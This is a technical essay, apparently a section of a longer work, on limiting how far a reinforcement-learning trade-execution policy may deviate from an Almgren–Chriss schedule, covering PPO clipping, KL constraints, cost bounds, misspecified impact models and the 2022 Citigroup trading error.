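A hard clip is a program step that limits the network's correction before the order reaches the market. If the network outputs a correction of −35% and δ is 0.2, the step changes it to −20%. It has to cover every trade, including the clean-up trade, and reject outputs that aren't valid numbers.

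A firm can instead subtract a penalty from the reward during training. Suppose a deviation of d percent has a penalty of cd² and an expected gain of gd, where g measures the strength of a market signal. The reward is then highest at d = g/(2c). If the firm sets c so that a typical signal leads to a deviation of 10%, a signal five times as strong leads to a deviation of 50%. A larger c reduces both deviations but sets no maximum.

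The calculation also assumes that training succeeds. The penalty shapes the network's parameters during training but does not constrain its output afterwards. In a live market situation that never occurred in the simulation, the network can output a deviation that would have been penalized heavily in training. A penalty can make large deviations rarer and may help a policy learn to work well near the schedule, but it cannot guarantee that any particular trade will stay close to it.

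### What clipping does in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, also includes a step called clipping. Clipping is easy to mistake for a limit on deviation from the schedule, especially because its parameter ε is often set to 0.2.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the method. During training, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action and draws one at random. After a batch of trials, the program estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better the action did than the policy's average in that situation. It then changes the parameters to make good actions more likely. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one. For each sampled action, PPO maximises

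min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Suppose the old policy chose a 10% slowdown with probability 0.1, and the slowdown turned out well. With ε = 0.2, PPO's clipped objective rises until the new policy's probability of choosing that slowdown reaches 0.12, then stays flat. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" describes this as removing the incentive to move the ratio of the new probability to the old one any further.

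Clipping compares the new policy with the policy from the previous round of training, not with the schedule. If one round raises the probability of a slowdown from 0.10 to 0.12, the next can raise it by another 20%, and after ten such rounds it is 0.62. Over hundreds of rounds the policy can move very far from the schedule, even if each round changes it only slightly. Clipping also limits changes in probabilities, not in the number of shares traded, so it would treat a 90% slowdown the same way as a smaller one.

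Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far a policy can move, even in a single round. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that it is neither a hard constraint nor a safety guarantee. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) measured the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. It exceeded 4 on almost all of their standard test problems, although the clipping range ended at 1.2. All the actions share the network's parameters, so an update that makes one action more likely can also raise the probability of another that is already past the limit. Depending on the task, 25% to 45% of a million samples met the condition under which this happens.

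*Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness when several agents train together. Once a sample's ratio passes the limit, its term in the objective is flat, so it provides no gradient to bring the ratio back, and the policy can drift arbitrarily far.

PPO also measures probability changes only for the actions that the policy sampled, as *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Suppose a policy follows the schedule with probability 0.6, slows down with probability 0.2 and speeds up with probability 0.2. If the sampled action was to follow the schedule, an update could move all 0.2 from slowing down to speeding up, and the measured ratio would still be 1.

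Wang, He and colleagues propose a change to PPO that pushes the ratio of new to old action probabilities back once the policy has moved too far. This further restrains how far each round of training moves the policy, but it still measures distance from the previous policy, so a firm that trains an execution agent with PPO needs a separate limit to keep it near the Almgren–Chriss schedule.

### Measuring distance when the policy is random

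A firm could limit the deviation by capping the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a policy with density p and a reference with density q, it is the average of ln(p/q) over actions drawn from the policy. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO, uses it to limit how much the policy changes at each update, and a firm could use the schedule as the reference instead.

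A divergence based on p/q, the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the schedule's, fails because the schedule isn't random. Suppose the schedule sells exactly 200,000 shares, and the policy draws its trade from a normal distribution with a mean of 200,000 shares and a standard deviation of 100. The schedule gives zero probability to almost every trade the policy might make, so q is zero and the divergence is infinite. Swapping the two distributions doesn't help, because the policy's continuous distribution gives zero probability to selling exactly 200,000 shares. The divergence is therefore infinite whether the policy typically misses the schedule by 100 shares or by 100,000.

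When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as Hendricks and Wilcox's nine factors, the divergence can be finite in one direction. If the policy chooses β = 1 with probability 0.9, the divergence of the schedule from the policy is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The divergence of the policy from the schedule is still infinite unless the policy always chooses β = 1.

The remedy is to replace the schedule with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, centred on the scheduled trade. If the policy is also Gaussian with the same standard deviation v, and its mean differs from the scheduled trade by d, most of the terms in the average cancel. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a paper on training generative models, uses the resulting formula:

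KL divergence = d²/(2v²)

A policy with a mean of 160,000 shares is 40,000 below the schedule. If v is 20,000, the divergence is 2, and if v is 2,000, it is 200. The divergence is therefore hard to interpret unless the firm also states v. As v approaches zero, the divergence again approaches infinity. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that a reference with a very small variance also makes the training updates explode, and that setting a minimum variance isn't enough to make learning effective.

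Wang, Gao and Li derive a Gaussian version of the schedule from the Almgren–Chriss model itself in a paper published in *Finance and Stochastics*. Their algorithm is an actor–critic method, in which an actor chooses trades and a critic estimates their long-term value. Cutuli (2023) gives the main steps in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Optimal Execution*, a set of slides on the paper.

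At each moment the trader chooses a probability density π over selling speeds z instead of a single speed. The objective includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the density is, with a weight ζ called the temperature. The bonus encourages the policy to try different speeds and learn from the results. The trader maximises the average of

az − ηz² − ζ ln π(z)

where η is the temporary impact coefficient and a combines the current price with the effect of selling on the value of what remains. The best density is proportional to exp((az − ηz²)/ζ). This is a Gaussian with mean a/(2η) and variance ζ/(2η). Solving for a shows that the mean is

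κ coth(κ(T − t)) × shares left

where coth is cosh divided by sinh. This is exactly the speed at which the Almgren–Chriss schedule would sell the current holding. As ζ falls to zero, the random policy converges to the ordinary schedule. The variance is smaller when temporary impact is high, because random changes in speed then cost more.

*Two Kinds of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time VWAP Targeting Execution* (2024) applies the same approach to orders that aim to match VWAP, and the best policy is again Gaussian.

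With this reference, a limit on the KL divergence limits how far the policy's mean may be from the schedule. Because the variance is constant, the limit allows the same deviation in shares every day, not the same percentage of the scheduled trade. With a standard deviation of 20,000 shares a day and a maximum divergence of 2, the mean may differ from the schedule by up to 40,000 shares, which is about 9% of the scheduled trade on the first day and 64% on the fifth. A firm that wants an equal percentage every day has to make the standard deviation proportional to the scheduled trade.

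A KL term can also serve as a penalty. *Policy and Value Iteration for Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Control* (2026) uses one in a simulated execution problem with 2,500 assets, where the reference is a mixture of Gaussians. The term is finite because the reference is spread out, but it can be hard to calculate. Some of the paper's policies produce trades through a long chain of random steps. The probability of the final trade is unavailable for these policies, and the paper reports only estimated bounds on their penalised objective.

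Even a strict limit on the divergence doesn't limit each trade, because a Gaussian has no largest or smallest value. In the example with a mean of 160,000 shares and a standard deviation of 20,000, about one draw in six is below 140,000, more than 30% under the schedule. Random draws also make the total number of shares traded uncertain. In Wang, Gao and Li's model the holding follows the average speed and reaches zero exactly at the deadline, but a program that sends randomly drawn orders will usually have some shares left over or run out early.

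Many firms would turn off the policy's randomness for live trading and use only its mean. The policy then outputs a single number in each period. Its divergence from the Gaussian schedule is infinite even if that number is close to the schedule's mean, so a limit on live trades has to be set in shares rather than divergence.

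## What a limited deviation can cost and gain

Suppose a firm keeps every trade within a fraction δ, say 20%, of the scheduled number of shares and makes the policy finish the order within that limit. The third premise of the safety argument is that this also limits the harm. It does in the Almgren–Chriss model, where the largest possible increase in the schedule-dependent cost is proportional to δ², so halving the limit cuts that increase to a quarter. But that cost is expected impact plus a risk penalty, and the money a particular sale brings in can change in proportion to δ.

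### The price of leaving the schedule

This bound follows from Almgren and Chriss's formulas in a few lines, though they do not state it. In *Optimal trading*, Bellani, Brigo and colleagues (2018) use a similar expansion to prove that a schedule is optimal.

Let dₖ = yₖ − xₖ be the number of extra shares that the policy holds after period k. It is zero at the start, and zero again at the end if the policy completes the order. The policy's trade in period k then differs from the scheduled one by dₖ₋₁ − dₖ. Putting the policy's trades and holdings into the formula for the schedule-dependent cost U gives the schedule's own cost, plus terms that contain d once, plus terms that contain d squared. The terms with a single d are

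2(η′/τ) Σ nₖ(dₖ₋₁ − dₖ) + 2λσ²τ Σ xₖdₖ

In the first sum, each dₖ appears twice, multiplied by nₖ₊₁ once and by −nₖ once. The schedule's optimality condition says that nₖ₊₁ − nₖ equals −(λσ²τ²/η′)xₖ. The first sum therefore cancels the second exactly, whatever the deviations are, and only the squared terms remain:

excess cost = (η′/τ) Σ (dₖ₋₁ − dₖ)² + λσ²τ Σ dₖ²

The first term penalizes trading less smoothly than the schedule, and the second penalizes holding more or fewer shares than the schedule prescribes. Neither term can be negative. Doubling every deviation quadruples the excess, and reversing the sign of every deviation leaves it unchanged.

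In the million-share example, suppose the policy sells 20% less than scheduled on the first day and then makes every later trade 16.9% larger than planned to finish on time. After the first day, it holds 91,600 more shares than scheduled. The excess cost is about $36,800, of which $26,400 comes from the changed trades and $10,400 from the extra holdings. Selling 20% more on the first day and making every later trade 16.9% smaller has the same excess cost.

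### A ceiling proportional to δ²

Under the trade limit, no trade differs from the scheduled one by more than δnₖ, so the first sum in the excess cost is at most δ² Σ nₖ².

The second sum needs the completion constraint. As the previous section showed, finishing the order within the limit keeps dₖ to at most δxₖ in either direction, so this sum is at most δ² Σ xₖ². Together, the two bounds give

excess cost ≤ δ² × schedule-dependent cost of the schedule

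The limit must also be at most 1, so that the policy never buys shares during a sale. A policy that bought and resold shares would pay the fixed dealing cost on the extra trades, and U does not include that cost.

The schedule-dependent cost in the example is $1,088,000, so δ = 0.2 limits the added cost to about $43,500, or 8.7 basis points of the order. No policy can reach this limit, because one that sells 20% less on some days has to sell more on others. A search through the extreme cases shows that the most expensive plan allowed adds about $37,900. It sells 20% less than the schedule on the first day, 20% more on the next three and 7% less on the last.

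This bound holds however the policy chooses its trades, but it assumes that the impact and volatility figures behind the schedule are right.

### What happens without completion inside the limit

The bound fails if the firm exempts a final clean-up trade from the limit. The next table compares several policies on the same order.

| Policy | Excess cost |
|---|---|
| 20% less on day 1, the rest in proportion | $36,800 |
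| Most expensive plan with δ = 0.2 and completion inside the limit | $37,900 |
| Fraction limit, 20% too slow every day until the last | $63,700 |
| Trade limit, 20% too slow for four days, then a clean-up trade | $195,900 |
| No sales for four days, then a clean-up trade | $4,897,000 |

Under the fraction limit, a policy that is behind schedule can make a last trade more than twice the planned size, which raises the excess cost above the $43,500 ceiling. With a clean-up trade, a policy that never sells more than 20% less than planned before the last day can cost four and a half times the ceiling.

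The last row is possible when δ = 1 and the program forces completion. The bound for δ = 1 is $1.09 million, but it doesn't apply here because the policy sells a million shares on a day when the schedule sells 62,100. The $4.9 million is made up of $1.65 million of extra impact and $3.25 million of extra risk penalty. Shorter periods would make the impact worse, because selling the same number of shares in half the time roughly doubles the temporary price concession.

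### Average cost and risk can each change more

The excess is small partly because two larger changes offset each other. Selling 20% more on the first day raises the expected shortfall by about $149,500, or 30 basis points, and lowers the risk penalty by $112,700. The difference is the $36,800 above. Selling 20% less lowers the expected shortfall by $96,700 but raises its standard deviation from $603,000 to $705,000.

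For small deviations, each of these changes is proportional to δ. At the Almgren–Chriss optimum, small changes in expected cost and the risk penalty cancel, except for a remainder proportional to δ². A trader whose risk aversion matches the λ used in the formula should therefore be nearly indifferent to the deviation, but a client who looks only at average execution cost will notice the 30 basis points.

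A policy with fixed deviations never holds more than 1 + δ times the scheduled number of shares, so the standard deviation of its shortfall is at most 1 + δ times the schedule's. In the example, this bound on risk is $724,000.

### Realised losses grow in proportion to δ

On any particular sale, the policy and the schedule also gain or lose different amounts from price moves. If the price falls by $2 while the policy holds 50,000 more shares than the schedule, the policy is $100,000 worse off. This loss is proportional to the number of extra shares, not to its square.

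Price moves make the policy's result differ from the schedule's by σ√τ Σ ξₖdₖ. If the deviations are fixed in advance, this difference has mean zero and standard deviation σ√τ √(Σ dₖ²). Because |dₖ| is at most δxₖ, the standard deviation is at most δ times that of the schedule's own shortfall, or about $121,000 for δ = 0.2.

A lasting price trend does more damage because the daily losses add up in one direction. Suppose the price falls by an average of 50 cents a day for a reason the model leaves out. The schedule itself loses about $521,000. A policy that sells too slowly can lose up to an additional δ times that amount, or about $104,000, from the trend alone.

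| δ | Ceiling on excess cost | Largest standard deviation of price-driven difference | Largest extra loss from a 50-cent daily fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $2,700 | $30,200 | $26,000 |
| 0.1 | $10,900 | $60,300 | $52,100 |
| 0.2 | $43,500 | $120,700 | $104,200 |
| 0.5 | $272,000 | $301,700 | $260,500 |

At δ = 0.05, the standard deviation of the cost difference can be 11 times the ceiling on the excess cost, so a firm that tests a policy on live orders will find the excess hard to detect. If each order's cost differs from the schedule's by a random amount of around $30,000, the average difference over 100 orders still has a standard error of about $3,000, which is more than the largest excess the limit allows.

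None of these figures is an absolute maximum, because a stock can lose a third of its value overnight. In the example, the policy could hold 91,600 extra shares after the first day, and such a drop would make it lose about $1.5 million more than the schedule would. A limit on shares caps the extra loss in dollars only if the firm also assumes a largest possible price move.

### Policies that react to the price

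A learned policy usually chooses its deviations in response to the market, so they are random when the order begins. The algebra still works on every price path, so the δ² ceiling holds if the trader measures risk as Forsyth and colleagues do, by adding up the squared fluctuations in the position's value during the sale. For most fixed plans, the two measures of risk agree.

The $2,700 ceiling can fail if the trader judges only the variance of the final result. Suppose δ is 0.05, and the policy follows the schedule on the first day. On the second day it sells 5% less if the price has risen and 5% more if it has fallen, then scales the later trades to finish the order. Losses on the shares then coincide with higher impact costs, so the results become more spread out. With normally distributed price moves, the total cost rises by about $7,900, nearly three times the ceiling.

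Reacting the other way lowers the total by about $6,300, a small version of the gain Lorenz and Almgren found for rules that sell faster after a rise. In both cases the main effect is proportional to δ, because the reaction links impact costs to price moves that have already happened. A firm that reports the variance of the final shortfall to clients can't rely on the δ² ceiling unless it also controls how the policy reacts to past prices.

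### What a known trend is worth

Deviating from the schedule can also earn money. With a correct forecast, holding extra shares before a price rise earns an amount proportional to the deviation, while the excess cost grows with the deviation's square, so a small enough deviation in the right direction always earns more than it costs.

Almgren and Chriss work this out for a constant trend of μ dollars a day. The best plan adds a correction to the original schedule. The correction depends on

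x̄ = μ/(2λσ²)

which is the number of shares that the trader would choose to hold as a permanent investment. The order size does not appear in the correction, and so it does not appear in the gain either.

In their example, the stock gains two cents a day, and x̄ is the holding of about 11,000 shares mentioned earlier. Their upper bound on the gain is the profit from holding the correction during the sale, about $425. Under the best plan, extra impact and risk offset exactly half of that profit, so the true gain is about $212, compared with an expected shortfall of $911,000 for the order.

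A trend of 50 cents a day is worth much more, because the gain rises with μ². If the price does rise by that amount every day, the best correction without a limit gains $132,700. It sells 24% less than scheduled on the first day and nearly three times the scheduled amount on the last. With δ = 0.2 and completion inside the limit, the best allowed plan gains $61,700, less than half of what the same correct forecast could gain without a limit.

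The same plan costs $22,600 if there is no trend and $106,900 if the price falls by 50 cents a day. If the trend is always 50 cents a day in one direction or the other, a policy that treats such forecasts as certain therefore has to get the direction right 63% of the time to break even. A policy that accounted for its own error rate would make smaller corrections.

### What short-term patterns are worth

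Most execution policies are designed to find patterns that last minutes. If each price move has a correlation of ρ with the next, then after a move of typical size the trader can expect a further change of about ρσ√τ dollars a share in the next period. Almgren and Chriss estimate how much a trader can earn by moving s shares from one period to the next.

The move earns about ρσ√τ × s. It also makes two equal trades of n shares unequal, n − s and n + s. The average of their squares is n² + s², so the impact cost rises by (η/τ)s² per period. Setting the derivative of the difference to zero gives

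best shift = ρστ^1.5/(2η)

gain per period = ρ²σ²τ²/(4η)

Neither formula depends on the scheduled trade n. With linear impact, a trader selling ten million shares should therefore shift the same number as one selling ten thousand, and will earn the same amount from the shift, as long as the smaller order has enough shares to shift.

Almgren and Chriss apply a more exact version to ten-minute periods in the same $50 stock. Their table gives the gain in dollars per day. The columns show the share of market volume a trader can sell before the price concession reaches one bid-ask spread, so liquidity increases to the right.

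| Correlation | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $257 | $514 | $1,286 | $2,571 |
| −0.2 | $64 | $129 | $321 | $643 |
| −0.1 | $19 | $38 | $96 | $192 |

Even the largest figure is less than $13,000 over five days, or 2.6 basis points of the order. The million-share example matches the first column, where the five-day total ranges from about $100 to $1,300.

The table covers only negative correlations, although Almgren and Chriss consider positive ones more common. Their formula divides the simple estimate by (1 − ρ)², because a move that tends to continue stays profitable for several periods. The result for a correlation of +0.5 is nine times the result for −0.5, or about $23,100 a day in the most liquid case.

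That difference depends on how one measures volatility. The formula fits if σ describes the size of ten-minute moves. In their appendix's price model, σ describes volatility over longer times, so moves that tend to continue must be smaller to produce the same daily volatility. Working through the equations with that σ gives a divisor of 1 − ρ² instead. Positive and negative correlations of the same strength are then worth the same, and the largest figure is about $7,700 a day.

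A correlation of 0.5 is far beyond what traders can expect. It would let a forecaster remove a quarter of the squared error in predicting the next move, while a correlation of 0.1 would remove 1%. *Multi-Horizon Echo State Network Prediction of Intraday Stock Returns* (2025) tests a type of neural network on intraday returns and reports that it reduced mean squared error by up to 0.87% compared with its benchmarks. This suggests that the row for −0.1 is the most relevant, although the benchmarks already included linear forecasts, so the reduction doesn't measure everything that is predictable.

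Order size matters somewhat more if impact is not linear. If the price concession grows with the square root of trading speed, Almgren and Chriss's formula for nonlinear impact implies that the gain does too. The order's impact cost grows faster, so the gain is still a shrinking share of that cost.

### Longer-lasting signals

Brigo and Piat (2016), in *Static vs adapted optimal execution strategies in two benchmark trading models*, compare the best fixed schedule with the best reactive one for a trader who buys a million shares at $100 over a day, in 14 half-hour periods. Price changes include a signal that has a correlation of 0.5 from one period to the next. They choose a generous standard deviation for the signal, about equal to that of the random price moves.

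Reacting to the signal still saves only about 0.02% of the cost of the purchase, or roughly $20,700. The dollar saving does not depend on the order size, so it would be about 0.2% of the cost for an order a tenth as large. Trading over a full week also raises the saving on the million-share order to close to 0.2%. The saving reaches 8.7% in their most extreme case, which combines a correlation of 0.9 with a strong signal at the start, but they consider that case unrealistic.

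Bellani, Brigo and two colleagues later found a case where reacting matters more. In their model, the signal is a price trend that the trader observes continuously and that fades slowly, halving in about seven units of time. The trend typically changes the price by about 0.22 per unit of time, compared with random moves of about 1. The order is ten shares at a price of 10. Applying their formulas gives a gain of about 0.24, or 24 basis points of the order's value, for a sale over ten units of time, and about 3.4% for a sale over fifty.

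They conclude that switching to a reactive strategy pays off. This is consistent with the earlier results on order size, because the gain in their model also doesn't grow with the order. Their signal is strong and long-lasting, and their order is small enough for the gain to matter. Their simulations don't test whether a real policy can find such a signal.

Almgren and Lorenz (2006), in *Bayesian Adaptive Trading with a Daily Cycle*, suggest one possible source. Large institutions decide overnight what to trade and then spread their orders over the day, which pushes the price steadily in one direction. A trader does not know the direction in the morning but can infer it from the price as the day goes on. If the unknown trend has a standard deviation of ν dollars a day, a risk-neutral trader who keeps updating the estimate gains on average

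(σ²T²/48η) ∫₀¹ (1 − u)³/(u + q)² du, where q = σ²/(ν²T)

For the stock in the million-share example, with ν = 0.50, this is about $130 if the order and the trend last one day, and about $59,900 if both last five days. With more time, the trader can estimate the trend more accurately and profit from it for longer. The second figure is too high for a real seller, because the formula allows the policy to buy shares during the sale when the price seems likely to rise.

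Again, the order size does not appear. Almgren and Lorenz describe the reactive part as a proprietary trading strategy added to the liquidation that would exist even if the trader had no shares to sell. Almgren and Chriss conclude that a desk trading for clients would profit more from such forecasts if it handled more securities, but not if it handled larger orders in the same securities.

### Choosing δ

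A firm can use the best shift to decide how much freedom a policy needs. A million shares sold at an even pace over five days comes to about 5,130 shares every ten minutes. The next table gives the best shift as a percentage of that ten-minute trade, using the simple formula and the same liquidity columns as before.

| Strength of correlation | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 7.6% | 15% |
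| 0.2 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 15% | 38% | 76% |

The smallest shift is 78 shares and the largest is 3,900. For this stock, with a correlation of 0.1, a limit of δ = 0.2 gives the policy 13 times as much room as it can use for this purpose.

These are the shifts for a price move of typical size, and the ideal shift grows in proportion to the move. If moves are normally distributed, a limit equal to the typical shift would clip about a third of the ideal trades but still preserve about 85% of the gain, because the last few shares in a large shift add little profit. A limit of half the typical shift preserves 58%, and one of twice the typical shift preserves about 99%. Loosening the limit further mostly increases the damage that a bad policy can do.

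Overtrading is also more dangerous than undertrading. If the policy shifts half the best amount, it keeps three quarters of the maximum gain. If it shifts twice the best amount, it earns nothing. If it shifts three times the best amount, or the best amount in the wrong direction, it loses three times the maximum gain. A firm that underestimates η by more than half would therefore lose money on a profitable signal. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) finds a similar imbalance in a model where impact fades gradually. Traders who underestimate how quickly it fades trade too slowly, so they miss some opportunities but do not suffer dramatic losses.

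A fixed percentage suits some orders much better than others. If the order doubles to two million shares, δ = 0.2 lets the policy shift twice as many shares. The best shift and its profit stay the same, but the ceiling on the excess cost quadruples to about $174,000. To keep the ceiling at its earlier level, the firm has to halve δ to 0.1. In general, δ should shrink in inverse proportion to the order size, which amounts to a fixed limit in shares.

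A percentage limit also becomes tighter as an order proceeds, even if the signal stays equally strong. A shift of 780 shares is about 7% of an average ten-minute trade on the first day of the Almgren–Chriss schedule but 49% on the last, so a 20% limit would allow the shift in an average trade on the first day but not on the last. The firm can instead cap the shift at a fixed number of shares or at δ times the scheduled trade, whichever is smaller. The δ² ceiling still applies if the policy completes the order within this combined limit, and large orders no longer give the policy room to deviate that it can't use.

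## When the schedule itself is wrong or known to others

The δ² ceiling is measured relative to the schedule, so it gives little assurance if the schedule is a bad plan. The price-impact model may have the wrong form, an estimate may be far off, or someone may type in the wrong order size. Other traders may also learn the schedule and trade on it. A tight limit contains the damage in some of these cases but stops the policy from correcting a mistake in others.

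### Impact that grows more slowly than the order

The Almgren–Chriss formula assumes that selling twice as fast doubles the price concession. Measurements of large orders suggest a flatter curve. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, studied every account that traded liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. In 2,299 samples, each covering one stock in one of two periods, they modeled an order's price impact as a power of its size. The exponent averaged 0.489, or 0.500 after a correction for bias, and chance could explain most of the variation between stocks. Under an exponent of one half, which traders call the square-root law, doubling an order raises its price impact by only 41%.

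Other recent estimates mostly agree. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) reconstructed large orders in Apple shares from 178 days of anonymous Nasdaq records and found that a square root fits clearly better than a straight line. *Fredholm Approach to Nonlinear Propagator Models* (Abi Jaber, Bondi and colleagues, 2025) put published exponents between 0.4 and 0.7. By contrast, *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) measured an exponent of about 0.32 on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, for orders that traders had announced in advance.

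The square-root law describes how far the price has moved by the end of a whole order. Computing a schedule requires the price concession at each trading speed, which can be derived from the law only with a further assumption. The simplest is that the temporary concession also follows a power law. *An Optimal Control Strategy for Execution of Large Stock Orders Using LSTMs* (Papanicolaou, Fu and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under this assumption, TWAP still minimises the expected cost for a seller who ignores risk if market volume is constant and there is no permanent impact.

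A risk-averse seller does have to change the plan. If the million-share order's temporary impact follows a square-root curve instead of a straight line, with the same 50-cent concession at 200,000 shares a day, the concession at 458,000 shares a day is 76 cents instead of $1.15. Fast selling is cheaper than the formula assumes, so the best plan sells about 690,000 shares on the first day instead of 458,000. Following the original schedule costs about $119,000 more than the best plan, or 24 basis points, counting both impact and the risk penalty.

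With δ = 0.2 and completion inside the limit, a policy that knows the true curve can recover about $74,000 of that. But a policy that sells as slowly as the limit allows adds about $110,000, two and a half times the $43,500 ceiling. The ceiling holds only if the schedule minimises the cost, because away from the minimum a small deviation changes the cost in proportion to δ.

The loss also depends on where the firm fits its straight line. If the line meets the curve at a million shares a day instead, the best plan sells about 522,000 shares on the first day, and the original schedule costs only $13,000 more than necessary.

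With the square-root curve, the best schedule also depends on order size. Doubling an order multiplies its temporary impact cost by 2.8 but still multiplies the variance by four, so the trader should sell a larger fraction of a larger order early. Almgren and Chriss's practical correction, a higher η for large orders, slows the sale instead.

### Impact that fades gradually

In the Almgren–Chriss model, temporary impact vanishes before the next trade and permanent impact never fades. Real impact seems to fade gradually. In *The "double" square-root law* (2025), another study of Tokyo data, the impact of a single market order decays as the inverse square root of time. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* estimates a time scale of 0.2 trading days for this decay, using about 190,000 futures orders by the hedge fund Capital Fund Management.

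Suppose that impact is linear and fades exponentially on that time scale, and that the seller ignores risk. Under the best plan, which Barone and Lillo trace to Obizhaeva and Wang, the seller first sells a block of shares, which pushes the price down, and then sells just fast enough to keep the price from recovering. At the deadline the seller sells a second block of the same size, because there are no later sales for its impact to harm. Each block is 1/(2 + T/0.2) of the order, with T in days, which is 14% of a one-day order and 3.7% of a five-day order.

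Traders on Hyperliquid behave in a similar way. Barone and Lillo reconstructed 4.3 million large orders that traders had split up and not announced. These orders traded 17% of their volume in the first twentieth of their duration and 18% in the last. A constant rate would put 5% in each. The smooth U shape matches the optimal schedule when price impact decays as a power of time, but it doesn't show whether traders save money by trading this way.

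A policy that must stay within 20% of TWAP can't trade in a U shape. If a one-day order is split into 39 ten-minute trades, the first can be at most 3.1% of the order, far less than the 14% block. Using the wrong schedule adds fairly little cost, however. Under the exponential model, TWAP's impact cost is 12% above the minimum for a one-day order and 4% above it for a five-day order.

Two other models favour fairly even trading. In *Optimal Execution with Passive Market Impact* (2026), where the trader posts limit orders and waits for others to accept them, the best schedule is closer to TWAP when impact fades than when it is permanent. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) compares simulated buy orders of equal size and duration. A flat schedule had a lower average price displacement, weighted by when the trades took place, than a front-loaded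 or back-loaded one. Neither comparison includes the risk penalty that makes the Almgren–Chriss schedule steep.

Steeper selling can be better under a square-root impact curve, while a flatter or U-shaped plan is better when impact fades, and no simple formula combines the two effects. Abi Jaber and colleagues describe the combined problem as long open and solve it numerically, one case at a time. A learned correction could help here. Li and Chen (2025), in *FlowOE*, trained a network to imitate Almgren–Chriss schedules and then to adjust them. They report that it beat schedules calibrated for each of the simulated markets, which all had changing volatility and nonlinear impact.

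A firm may not notice that it has misjudged how quickly price impact fades. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* reports that assuming linear impact halves the share of price variation that the model explains, but getting the fading time wrong by a factor of ten reduces that share by less than 2%. Trading profits can still depend heavily on the fading time. For traders acting on forecasts, assuming linear impact is cautious, because it overstates the cost of large trades and so rarely turns a profitable strategy into a losing one. Overestimating the curvature of impact leads to overtrading and can cause losses even when the forecast is right.

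### Wrong estimates of volatility and impact

Suppose the model is right but one of its parameters is off by a factor of two. The schedule depends on the ratio λσ²/η′, so doubling σ has the same effect as quadrupling risk aversion. The next table shows the five-day schedule computed from each wrong estimate and evaluated with the true values. The last column shows the result when a policy that knows the true values corrects the schedule as well as it can while staying within the limit δ = 0.2 and completing the order.

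| Estimate used | Sold on day 1 | Excess cost | Excess cost after the best allowed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| η twice its true value | 360,000 | $60,000 | $6,500 |
| η half its true value | 580,600 | $78,100 | $24,200 |
| σ twice its true value | 688,300 | $255,800 | $157,300 |
| σ half its true value | 294,700 | $175,600 | $62,600 |

The losses range from 12 to 51 basis points of the order. A well-informed policy that stays within the limit can recover most of the loss from an error in η, but less than half of the loss when the firm thinks volatility is twice its true level.

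An uninformed policy can do more harm than the firm expects. If the firm mistakenly uses half the true σ, it will calculate that deviating can cost at most about $28,000. A policy that sells as slowly as the limit allows would add about $181,000 to the cost, because the firm has also underestimated the risk of holding the extra shares.

Widening δ would help a good policy correct these errors but would also let a bad one depart further from the schedule. The firm can instead keep δ tight and recompute the schedule when its estimates change. This works best for errors in volatility. If price moves were independent and normally distributed, 390 one-minute moves would be enough to estimate a day's volatility to within about 4%. A factor-of-two error is therefore more likely to come from a sudden change in the market than from too little data. Temporary impact is harder to separate from ordinary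 price moves, but errors in it cost less in this example.

Better estimates of σ and η don't protect against the unmodelled price trends covered in the previous section.

### An order of the wrong size

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer set out to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the program created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

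The trader checked the total in only one field. That field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price, but a data feed was down and the program used −1 as the price, so the field read −58,000,000, which looked right. A window then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that the system allowed a trader to override.

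Limits that nobody on the desk could override stopped $248 billion of the basket. Missing data and closed markets stopped another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a VWAP algorithm to sell over the rest of the day. While it was trading, automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest about 14 minutes after the order was placed. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

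The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, imposed a further £33.9 million.

According to the FCA, the VWAP algorithm performed as the firm expected. It divided each order into small pieces and followed its schedule. Spreading the sale over the day gave the trader time to cancel, but the algorithm did not check whether the order was the right size.

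A limit on deviation would not have helped, because a policy that had to stay within 20% of the schedule would still have sold at least 80% of the wrong amount. Even if the network had detected that the order was absurd, the limit and the completion constraint would have required it to keep selling.

A limit set independently of the order could have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk capped basket value at $4 billion, but the London desk had no cap. The FCA also found that limiting each order to 95% of the stock's average daily volume, as the firm did for orders that bypassed its algorithms, would have cancelled all of these orders. Such limits have to be reasonably tight to catch smaller errors. A $4 billion limit would not catch a typing error that turned $58 million into $580 million.

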